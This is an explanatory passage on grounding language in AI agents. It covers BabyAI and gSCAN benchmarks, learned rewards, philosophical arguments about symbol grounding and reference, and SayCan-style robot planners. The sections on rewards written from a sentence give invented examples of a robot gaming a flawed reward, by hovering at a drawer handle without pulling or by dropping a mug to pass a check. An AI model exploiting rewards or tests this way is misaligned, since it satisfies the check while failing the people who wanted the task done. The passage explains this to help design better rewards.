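The agent could also combine words. After training on about 90% of the pairs of colours and shapes, it followed instructions that used the remaining pairs. In these tests the wrong object also had an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape, so the agent couldn't succeed by ruling out the object it knew. But there were only two objects, so recognising just the colour or the shape could often be enough. The agent applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but it did less well at applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours.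 The published curves average the best five of 16 training settings, so a typical run did worse. The agent learned to fetch an object from a particular room only after four lessons of increasing difficulty.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), also from DeepMind, extended this kind of instruction-following to commercial video games. Its agent learned mainly by imitating recordings of people playing, and parts of its vision system were pretrained, which reduced the training needed to interpret images. Robot models trained on demonstrations reduce this training in much the same way.

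### Counting the practice in BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measures how much practice an agent needs. It uses a simulated grid, also called BabyAI, which Carta and colleagues later used for their language model. The instructions come from a formal grammar for a small part of English, which allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. A program called the verifier checks whether the agent has carried out each one. A hand-written bot acts as the teacher and can demonstrate any task.

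The platform has 19 levels, and an agent solves a level when it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The researchers estimated how much practice an agent needs to solve a level when it imitates the bot and when it learns from reward. These four levels take place in a single room.

| Level | Task | Demonstrations needed | Episodes needed with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
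| GoToLocal | Go to the object named | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by its location | 204,000–241,000 | 1,447,000–1,643,000 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |

In GoToRedBall the instruction never changes, so the agent can ignore it. The first row therefore shows how much practice an agent needs to learn to see and move in a small grid. GoToLocal also requires the agent to understand which object the instruction names, and it takes about three times as much practice of either kind.

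A person who took ten seconds over each of the 50,000 demonstrations for the first level would need about 139 hours to teach one command. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a human teacher was realistic. On the hardest level, a million demonstrations produced only 77% success.

Some useful improvements came quickly, but they fell far short of a thousandfold. When the bot demonstrated only the tasks that the agent had failed, the agent needed about 1.5 to 5 times fewer demonstrations on the three easiest levels. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the network, which cut the practice needed to learn from reward by up to a factor of three and raised success on the hardest level to 90.4%.

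Language models made a much bigger difference. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model given further training with reinforcement learning succeeded on 96.67% of BabyAI tasks, compared with 94.44% for OpenAI's o3 and 86.67% for GPT-4o. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists BabyAI first among six games ordered from easy to hard.

These models have already learned from text what "next to" and "red" mean, and they usually don't have to see the grid. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a program with fixed rules turns the scene into a written description and the model replies with an action. The agents of 2018 had to learn what a ball looked like in their observations, but here the program identifies it for the model. High scores therefore show that language models can understand and plan BabyAI's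 tasks, which was very hard for the agents of 2018, but are weak evidence that the models could find the ball themselves.

### New combinations in gSCAN

BabyAI measures the total amount of practice an agent needs, so a failure there could be due to poor vision, rare rewards or the language. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) isolates the language with a test called gSCAN. The agent receives a grid as a table of object properties, so it has no images to interpret. It learns from more than 300,000 commands paired with the correct actions, so it doesn't depend on rare rewards. The researchers then test it on combinations they kept out of training, and count a command as correct only if every action is right.

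For example, the agent learns to pull things, and to push things while spinning, which means making four left turns before each move. Then it has to pull something while spinning. In another test, its target is a red square for the first time, though it has seen red things and squares before.

Ruis and colleagues used a standard network. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In their transformer, the words and the grid could influence each other. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, added worked examples. The table shows the percentage of commands that each system performed exactly.

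| Test | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Spilsbury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands like those in training | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Red square as the target | 24 | 99 | 98 |
| "Small" for a circle that was never the small one in training | 35 | 99 | 99 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 | 80 |
| Target to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0 | 0 | 0 |

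The transformer solved the tests of identifying the right object. Its remaining failures were mostly in movement. When asked to pull something while spinning, it ended up in the right place 88% of the time but usually got the actions wrong. With south-west targets, it reached the right column in 33% of cases and the right row in 45%, but never both. The agent had learned to go south and to go west, but it had never needed the sequence of turns that combines them.

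In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) tried adding more examples. They invented 150 extra adverbs, each with its own manner of moving, but a standard network still couldn't combine a known verb with a known adverb in a new way. A network with separate parts for finding objects, planning the route, pushing or pulling, and applying the adverb did much better, with gains of 70 and 40 percentage points on two tests that earlier methods had not improved. But Ruis and Lake chose these parts by hand and trained each one on correct answers, so their method still needed some of the handwork that Winograd's did.

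Spilsbury and colleagues' worked examples required less knowledge of the task. Given "pull the red square while spinning", one network writes related commands for the same scene, such as "push the red square while spinning" and "pull the red square". A second network carries them out, and a third uses the results as examples for the original command. During training, the researchers kept changing which symbol stood for which action, so the third network had to learn from the examples instead of memorising sequences. Without this shuffling, success on "pull while spinning" fell from 80% to 18%. The full method reached 59% on commands that a language model had reworded to resemble ordinary English.

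Even agents that pass these tests have needed a lot of data. Qiu and colleagues found that performance on most gSCAN tests dropped sharply with less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples, even though gSCAN has only 18 words. In *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) needed only a handful of demonstrations for a simpler navigation task. They pushed their network to link each word with only a few object properties, to keep "red" from also depending on shape.

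The tests also leave out the role of word order. *ReaSCAN* (2021) points out that an agent can understand any gSCAN command from its set of words alone. That would not work for "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup", which use the same words but mean different things. The problem also extends beyond agents in a grid. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) studies it in text-only tasks, using networks that practise learning new words.

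### Corrections in the middle of a task

People who give instructions also comment on how the listener carries them out. *Yes, this Way! Learning to Ground Referring Expressions into Actions* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to use such comments. The agent moved a gripper over a board with four or eight pieces of different shapes and colours. A simulated teacher first described the target piece. When the gripper had moved more than three squares since the last comment, or was over a piece, the teacher said something like "Yes this way" or "Not this direction".

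The agent began without knowing what these comments meant. It got a reward only at the end, and the reward was larger if it took the right piece quickly.

The teacher decided what to put in its first description by trying position, colour and shape in a set order until the target stood out from the other pieces. The researchers varied this order.

| Properties the teacher tried first | Success without comments | Success with comments |
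|---|---|---|
| Position, then colour | 73% | 94% |
| Colour, then position | 39% | 88% |
| Shape, then colour | 13% | 71% |

The agent with comments also did better on a larger board with 12 or 18 pieces, where success rose from 39% to 81%. The comments helped most when the first description was least useful, which suggests that they made up for missing information.

The agent still received comments during the tests, so the results don't show that it understood the original descriptions any better. It could have learned to follow the comments as in a game of hot and cold. The teacher was also a program that was never wrong or late, and it used only 33 words, including those in the descriptions. A person might say "no, the other one", which makes sense only to a listener who remembers which piece they just passed over.

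Corrections can also change a plan already under way. Tayal and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sharma and others in which short, spoken-style corrections fixed a robot's mistaken step without disrupting the rest of its plan.

### Rewards written from a sentence

A language model can reduce the work of writing a checkable reward for every instruction by writing the checking program itself. Researchers often call this approach language-to-reward. In Eureka, which Ma and others published in 2024, a language model writes code for a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code using a summary of the training.

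An invented example shows why the revisions matter. Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and the first version of the code gives a reward of 1 − d at each step, where d is the distance in metres from the robot's hand to the handle. It also gives 10 points when the drawer opens, which ends the episode. A robot that opens the drawer at step 20 gets at most 30 points, while one that keeps its hand on the handle for 100 steps without pulling gets close to 100. Training would therefore teach the robot to hold the handle without pulling. The summary would show a hand that is always close and a drawer that never opens, and the model could then raise the reward for opening it. Revising the reward this way works only if something measures whether the drawer is open, which a simulator does automatically.

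*Self-driven Grounding* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar idea in BabyAI. For each instruction, a language model proposes smaller goals and writes a function for each that returns 1 when the agent has reached it and 0 otherwise. Small networks learn to reach these goals using the functions as rewards. If reaching the goals also completes the original task, the system keeps them, groups similar ones and trains a reusable skill for each group, such as finding or picking up an object. The language model then writes programs that call these skills.

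Without any demonstrations, the system succeeded on 99.9% of tasks in GoToLocal and 75.9% on the hardest level, close to the 77% that imitation learning had reached there with a million demonstrations. Without the learned skills, the language model had to choose each turn and step itself, and it succeeded on 55.1% of tasks in GoToLocal and 0% on the hardest level. It could generate descriptions of what needed doing, but it couldn't control the agent well enough to carry them out.

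Even without demonstrations, the agent had help that a robot at home would lack. BabyAI supplied functions that listed the objects in view and a signal for whether the whole task was complete.

Writing a reward from a sentence also doesn't necessarily produce a robot that people can talk to, because the policy may never receive the sentence. A robot trained this way to open drawers will open a drawer whatever anyone says to it, unless its designers add the instruction as an input. InstructRL has the same limitation, since its agent can't take new instructions after training.

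### Where words still fail to map

In a 2026 survey of this work, Tayal and colleagues argue that many agents fail because of poor grounding rather than poor optimisation. A longer, more detailed instruction doesn't necessarily help, because the agent must be able to connect it to something it can observe, do or check.

For goals, the main difficulty is still new combinations of familiar parts. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading language models covered only about 75% of what was asked when they had to satisfy several constraints at once. Models have since improved a great deal, so the figure may be out of date.

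Text is useful because an agent can learn a task from written scenes and then carry it out in a simulated 3D house, as Shridhar and others showed in 2020. But descriptions can leave out information. If an agent reads only that "a mug is on the counter" and not that the mug is full, it has no reason to carry the mug upright.

When an instruction is about actions, the robot has to work out how much of its behaviour the instruction covers. Someone who says "slower" while a robot is pouring probably means the pouring, but someone who says it while the robot is clearing the table may want it to move more slowly for the rest of the evening.

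A reward program can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. A model asked to write a test for "put the mug away" might check only that the mug is no longer on the table, and a robot could pass that test by dropping the mug on the floor. Some newer methods use more evidence of what the person wanted. Tayal and colleagues describe one that revises the reward code using recorded attempts, without retraining the agent each time, and another that writes the reward from a video of someone doing the task.

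## Whether words learned from text refer to anything

Language models do well at BabyAI because they have already learned words such as "red" and "next to" from text. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether words learned this way refer to anything. The dispute goes back to an argument about older AI programs, which applied rules to symbols.

### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued in four steps:

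1. A program of this kind handles symbols by their shapes alone. Its rules never mention what the symbols stand for.
2. A definition links a symbol only to other symbols.
3. Someone who doesn't know what any symbol means therefore can't find out from definitions, however many they read.
4. So some symbols must get their meaning in another way, and the likeliest way is through perception.

The dictionary example supports the third step. Learning Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would be extremely hard, though codebreakers, who already had a first language and experience of the world, have done similar things. Learning Chinese as a first language this way would be impossible, because every entry leads to more unknown characters. Harnad adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary.

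Only some words need a direct link to the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then identify a zebra on first seeing one. But if a dictionary defines "large" as "not small" and "small" as "not large", a reader has to learn at least one of the two by other means. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must learn without definitions before definitions can teach the rest.

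Harnad proposed two kinds of inner representation for the words that do need a link. Copies of how things look let a person tell one horse from another. Feature detectors, which respond to what horses share and mules lack, let a person identify an animal as a horse. He thought neural networks could learn the detectors.

The philosopher John Searle doubted that giving a computer senses would help it understand words. In 1980, he imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his view that input from cameras and microphones would be "just more Chinese". On Harnad's account, a horse detector differs from another page of Chinese because horses themselves trigger it.

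### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this reasoning to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is about something outside language.

In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is brilliant at finding patterns and learns to predict how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

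The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", which it has seen in reply to similar messages. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what a stick is. Its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because she supplied the meaning.

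Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, and that more text wouldn't change this. They allow that other data could help. For example, a large collection of computer code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and a learner that could recognise these tests would have partial grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so that part of the story has not held up. In their version, the castaways may never notice the octopus. The disagreement is then about whether replies good enough to fool anyone could still be meaningless.

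Bender and Koller also point to how children learn language. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers whose parents name what the child is already looking at tend to have larger vocabularies. These findings are good evidence that children rely on common ground when they learn words, but weak evidence about machines, which read far more words than any child hears and may learn from them differently.

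### What text preserves about colour

The first reply concerns the second step of Harnad's argument. Definitions link words only to words, but people write most text to describe things, so its patterns partly follow patterns in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "veni, vidi, vici" (I came, I saw, I conquered), where the order of the words matches the order of the events.

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a script that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would be enough to translate the whole book. Turning a random string of the same length into an encyclopaedia would require a key as long as the encyclopaedia itself, because all the information would have to come from the key. The unreadable book therefore already contains information about the world,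 even though no reader can use it.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested this idea on colour. They used an existing dataset in which 51 English speakers had named 330 colour samples. They placed each sample in a standard colour space, where the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the positions of the samples given that name. They then compared these positions, in two ways, with the representations of the same words in three models trained only on text.

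The first comparison ranks pairs of colours by similarity, once using the model's representations and once using the colour space, and measures how well the two rankings agree. Violet and purple, for example, should rank as more similar than violet and olive. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The second comparison fits a linear map from the model's representations to the colour space and tests it on samples left out of the fitting. Its score is the share of the variation the map explains, minus the share it explains when the researchers shuffle the colours.

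| Source of the colour words | Agreement in ranking | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of neighbouring words (window of three) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, best layer (average layer) | 0.24 (0.19) | 0.76 (0.75) |
| ELECTRA, best layer (average layer) | 0.23 (0.16) | 0.78 (0.76) |

Text preserves some of the structure of colour, since the rankings no longer agreed significantly once the researchers shuffled the colours. But the agreement is modest. A score of 0.24 means the two rankings put about 62% of comparisons in the same order, against 50% by chance. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models encode colour markedly better than simple word statistics do. The linear map partly supports this, but on the ranking test BERT's best layer barely beat fastText and its average layer did worse. The models tested are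 small by current standards, and within the BERT family the larger ones generally did better.

The evidence on directions and distances is weaker. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the coordinates of places, the distances and bearings between them, and a rule for what counts as "close", then asked them about direction and distance. The best result was Qwen3-8B's 66.7% on distance questions with three options, where guessing would score 33%. That is poor for a test that supplies all the facts, although Qwen3-8B is a small model. The models' answers were also often inconsistent.

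### Moving "elephant" into a model that sees

Newer experiments compare language models with image models. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, they come to represent the world in similar ways, whatever kind of data they trained on. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of things.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether they could convert one model's internal representation of a word into another's. For each word, they calculated which change to a model's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word. This change is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Two models use different coordinates, so their arrows for "dog" don't match. But if both arrange their words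 in the same pattern, a single rotation will line up all the arrows.

The researchers used 1,446 words, not including "elephant" or "dog", to find the rotation that best maps vectors from Llama-3.1-8B onto vectors in the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. Llama has read only text. They subtracted its vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen then answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

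In a stricter test, they put two copies of a photograph side by side and changed only one half. They used 24 pairs of objects and four language models, one of which had also been trained on images.

| Change to one half of the picture | Qwen reports the new object in that half |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Arrow rotated using mismatched words | 0% |
| Arrow rotated from a language model | 92% |
| Qwen's own arrow for the new object | 100% |
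| A real photograph of the new object | 90% |

On whole photographs, the three text-only models succeeded 91% of the time, so the fourth model's image training doesn't explain the result.

Qwen had learned what an elephant looks like from images paired with text. Llama supplied only the position of "elephant" among other words, and the 1,446 matched words were enough to find the corresponding position in Qwen. Those matched words served the same purpose as Armstrong's short bilingual text. This weakens Harnad's remark about Chinese literature, since a large body of text becomes very informative once a learner has a modest number of links. It does not weaken the third step of his argument, because the researchers had to provide the links.

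Qwen's paired training could also have arranged its image representations to suit language. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without processing any text. A rotated arrow from a language model raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold. But on a logarithmic scale, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own arrow, and transfer in the reverse direction reached 20%. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, and the right category ranked above all the related ones in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

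Even these classifiers learned something from people, because people had chosen the 1,000 categories. Image models trained without labels did not align with language models at all on this measure.

Other comparisons also show a partial match between text and image models. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that models trained only on images and models trained only on text represent matching pictures and captions in partly similar ways. The similarity collapsed when they removed objects from the picture or scrambled the caption's words. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the usual similarity scores for network size, which can inflate them. They then found little evidence that models arrange items more similarly overall as they grow, although the models still increasingly matched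 in which items they place close together. According to *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), the match between text and image models keeps improving in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but it remains far below the match between two models of the same kind.

### Reference at second hand

The next reply concerns the third step. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never come across enriched uranium but can still talk about it. Their word refers to uranium because it reached them through a chain of speakers going back to people who handled it. A language model learns from the writing of people who have dealt with mugs, sinks and uranium, so it could be part of that chain too.

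The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who has never seen uranium has seen metal, felt heavy things and been ill, and can use these experiences to make sense of what others say about it. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes can likewise learn what a zebra is from a description. A text-only model has no such experience to draw on for any word. Defenders of inherited reference therefore have to hold that the chain of speakers is enough even for a learner with no direct experience of anything.

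Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the chain isn't enough. They call their version of the puzzle the vector grounding problem, because language models work with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of symbols. Vectors are less arbitrary than symbols, since training gives words with similar uses similar vectors, but a vector that relates only to other vectors is no better grounded than a character in the Chinese dictionary.

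### When a state has the function of tracking the world

Their solution draws on a theory from the philosophy of biology. Hearts make noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, if the system uses the information, and if evolution or learning preserved the state for that reason. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because they help animals detect edges. When an optical illusion triggers these neurons, they represent an edge that isn't there. Smoke also carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so it can't misrepresent fire.

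Predicting the next word seems to give a model's states a function that concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can add other functions. After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose the raters prefer the more accurate answer. If the model produces "two" and "four" when asked how many moons Mars has, training makes "two" more likely. Over many such questions, training strengthens the internal states that track facts, and those states acquire the function of tracking facts.

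Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes make a network's internal states refer to something. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without being given the rules or a board. Its internal states still came to encode which player held each square, because tracking the board was an efficient way to predict the moves. When researchers changed one of these states to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a game with fixed rules is a special case and that most text is far messier.

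The argument from ratings has a gap, because raters usually judge an answer by what they believe or can look up. If they all share a false belief, training will reward the model for repeating it. One could therefore say that the model's states acquire the function of tracking what raters believe, rather than tracking the world. The two give the same result when the raters are right, and only checks against the world, such as whether a robot succeeds in lifting a cup, would clearly favour the view that the states track the world.

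Another philosopher, Grindrod, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should decide whether a model's words mean anything, when the earlier stage produces most of its ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressive performance are separate matters, and that even simple animals have internal states with meaning. They accept that if a model's numbers happened by luck to match those of a trained model exactly, its outputs would be the same but its words would refer to nothing, because it had no history of learning. Reference in this sense therefore can't help predict what a model will do next. It also doesn't settle whether the model understands, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what this kind of grounding gains us.

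They partly agree with Searle on the fourth step, about perception. Adding pictures or a body makes no difference to reference unless training gives the model's states a new function. If a robot takes its plans from a language model but the results of its movements never change the model, the model's states gain no new function. If training on those results does change the model, its states may come to track what matters for a successful grasp. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) offers similar evidence about images. It compared vision-language models with text-only models from the same families and found no additional visual structure in how the vision-language models represented text.

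### Three hard cases

A text-only model describing a room it has never sensed might write, "There is a red mug in the sink." According to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, the reader supplies all the meaning. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, "mug" may well refer to mugs. Even if it does, nothing in the model depends on whether there is a mug in this particular sink, so the sentence is no more useful to someone looking for a mug than a guess about a stranger's kitchen. If the room's owner first types a description of it, what the model writes can be as reliable as that description.

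A thermostat has the opposite strengths. Its state changes with the temperature of its room, and it switches on the heating when the room gets cold. It seems to meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, since its makers included the sensor because it tracks temperature. If so, even a very simple device can refer in their sense. Harnad uses the thermostat as an example of something that behaves as if it followed a rule without representing one. It has no parts it could recombine to express "the kitchen is colder than the hall", so a reliable link to the world is not enough for language.

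The third case is a robot that always fetches the mug when someone says "mug" but can't define the word. Small children can't define it either, and few people would say that "mug" means nothing to them. Harnad would still call the word only a label at this stage, even if the robot reliably used it for one kind of object. He would want to see the robot combine words, for instance by fetching "the mug with stripes" the first time someone asks, and also describe things and respond to descriptions. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the robot's internal states refer to mugs if training selected those states because they helped it find mugs. On Bender and Koller's, the robot understands the request to the extent that it works out what the speaker wants. All of this assumes that the robot responds to the word and doesn't simply fetch whatever is on the table, which has to be tested separately.

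The robot has the best claim of the three to a grounded word, though it would do worst in a conversation about mugs.

### Meaning and the ability to act

Whether a model's words have meaning is a different question from whether a particular body can act on them. A person with both arms in plaster understands "lift the mug" but can't do it. If engineers move a language model from a robot with a wide gripper to one with a narrow gripper, "lift the mug" means whatever it meant before, but the second robot may be unable to lift it.

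The experiments on colour and on Qwen bear only on meaning, and suggest that text captures a good deal about how things relate. A model could place "mug" perfectly among other words and still have no information about how heavy a particular mug is or whether the gripper will slip. An agent can learn such things by trial and error, which is how Carta and colleagues' language model learned to use words effectively in a grid world.

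Engineers can also connect words to actions by hand. Cohen and colleagues describe systems, including SayCan, in which a language model translates a request into items from a fixed list of skills, and separate controllers carry out each skill. They point out that researchers have given this list little attention, although it is critical. If "pour" isn't on the list, the robot can't pour the tea, whether or not the language model's word "pour" refers to anything.

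## Language models as planners for a robot

A language model can describe how to clean up a spilled drink because people have written about it many times, but some of the steps it suggests may be impossible for a particular robot in a particular kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. If someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which the robot can't use and the room may not contain. If someone asks how a robot would bring them an apple, the model may suggest buying one at a nearby store.

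SayCan, a system built by Ahn and colleagues at Google, connected a language model with no experience of robots to a robot that had already learned a list of skills. The language model chose the steps, and other networks moved the robot.

### How SayCan chooses a step

Each skill on the list has a short description, such as "find a sponge". The language model doesn't write its own plan. It only assigns a probability to each description as the next step, so it can't choose vacuuming. The system then multiplies this probability by an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation:

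score = p(description | request, steps so far) × p(success | what the robot sees, description)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score and adds that skill's description to the text. The system then scores all the skills again, and the cycle repeats until "done" scores highest.

The estimate of success comes from reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 at the end of an attempt if the skill worked and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. A skill that works seven times out of ten from a given position has an expected reward of 0.7. A network learns to predict this number from the camera image and the skill's description. A separate network, trained to imitate demonstrations, often controlled the arm because imitation produced better movements at the time.

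Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone reports a spill, and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The language model gives picking up the sponge a higher probability than finding one, but the robot can't pick it up from where it is, so finding a sponge gets the higher score. Once the sponge is in front of the robot, the estimated chance of success for picking it up might rise to 0.85. The text now includes "1. find a sponge", so the language model might give picking it up a probability of 0.8. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.68, and the robot picks up the sponge.

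The language model never receives an image. Only the networks that estimate success and move the arm link the word "sponge" to the actual sponge. If the estimated chance of finding a sponge were wrongly 0.02, the score for that step would fall to 0.006, and the robot would try to grasp a sponge that isn't there.

### Results in two kitchens

The robot had one arm on a wheeled base, and the language model was Google's PaLM. Ahn and colleagues list 551 skills involving 17 objects. They gave the robot 101 requests, first in the replica office kitchen where it had learned its skills and then in the real kitchen. Three people judged whether each plan was right and whether the robot carried it out, and at least two had to agree for either to count as a success.

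In the copy of the kitchen, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the requests. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The researchers also had the language model choose skills without the estimates of success.

| Requests | Correct plans with the estimates | Correct plans without them |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% |
| Steps spelled out ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 93% | 93% |
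| Answer depends on what the robot has already done | 64% | 18% |
| Long tasks | 73% | 67% |

In these figures, the estimates roughly halved the errors, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues describe the estimates as nearly doubling performance. The largest gain was on requests such as "Put the coke on the counter", which the robot might receive while already holding the can. The right next step then depends on the scene, which the language model can't see.

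About 65% of the errors came from the language model. It often stopped long tasks early, for example after bringing one of two objects, and it struggled with negation, as in "a snack that isn't an apple". Having it write a short explanation before choosing helped with negation. Switching to an older language model, FLAN, with the same skills lowered correct plans to 70% and completed requests to 61%. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so these errors should now be much rarer.

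A better planner can't make up for a weak skill, though. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them. The robot still needed the planner. It completed none of the 101 requests when the researchers sent them whole to the network that controlled its movements, because that network had learned only short descriptions of single skills.

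### Feedback in words and plans in code

SayCan adds a skill's description to the language model's prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the gripper drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and the model then favours bringing the sponge to the person. SayCan's estimates of whether each skill will succeed may prevent this, but they are its only information about the scene.

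Inner Monologue, which Huang and others built on SayCan later in 2022, adds reports about the scene to the text. Ahn and colleagues list three sources for these reports: programs that detect whether a skill worked, programs that describe the scene, and people. A line such as "the robot is not holding the sponge" would make picking up the sponge a likely next step again. A person can also correct the robot by adding a sentence.

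In Code as Policies, published by Liang and others the same year, the language model writes a short program instead of choosing from a list of sentences. For "line up the red mugs on the tray, ten centimetres apart", it might write something like this:

```
mugs = find_objects("red mug")
for i, mug in enumerate(mugs):
    pick(mug)
    place(mug, tray.left_edge + 10 * i)
```

A list of sentences would need a separate entry for every spacing and every number of mugs, while the program handles them with a loop and some arithmetic.

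In all three systems, the language model relies on a fixed set of skills or functions that people supplied and does not see the scene itself. SayCan's language model receives no description of the scene, and the other two depend on the output of other programs. If `find_objects` returns each mug's position but not that one mug is inside another, the program may try to lift the lower one.

A small experiment suggests how much these limits can hurt the performance of a much stronger model. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When the model read text descriptions and chose from preset motions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.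 The model gained images and freedom of movement together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) replaced only the camera images with detailed descriptions written by another model. Older versions of Anthropic's Claude did better with the descriptions, because they were poor at judging positions from an image. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. So describing the scene in words probably helped early planners, but a stronger model loses information it could have got from the image.

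### Letting reward change the language model

SayCan's language model also does not learn from the robot's successes or failures. If the robot fails at the same step a hundred times, the model's probabilities for that step do not change. Carta and colleagues kept SayCan's method of scoring fixed phrases but used reward to update the language model.

Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, plays the text version of BabyAI. The agent chooses among six commands, each with a chance proportional to the probability the model assigns it. For example, if "go forward" gets 0.03, "turn left" 0.01 and the other four 0.01 in total, the agent goes forward 60% of the time. The agent doesn't need a separate estimate of success, because training by reward makes the model's probabilities reflect what works in BabyAI's grid.

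The language model learned a mix of tasks, such as going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door. It reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000. A version of the model that had not learned from text first was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps, as was a small network designed for text games. A conventional agent that received the grid as symbols almost reached 0.4. When the researchers added useless commands such as "sleep" and "think", the language model learned just as quickly, while the other agents did worse.

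The agent trained by reward also did better at going to an object, scoring 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the same model trained to imitate a bot that never fails.

Carta and colleagues then changed the words. New nouns such as "tree" made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered success by only 13%, so the agent had learned to use the words for directions and distances whatever the object was called. Three other changes caused much bigger problems:

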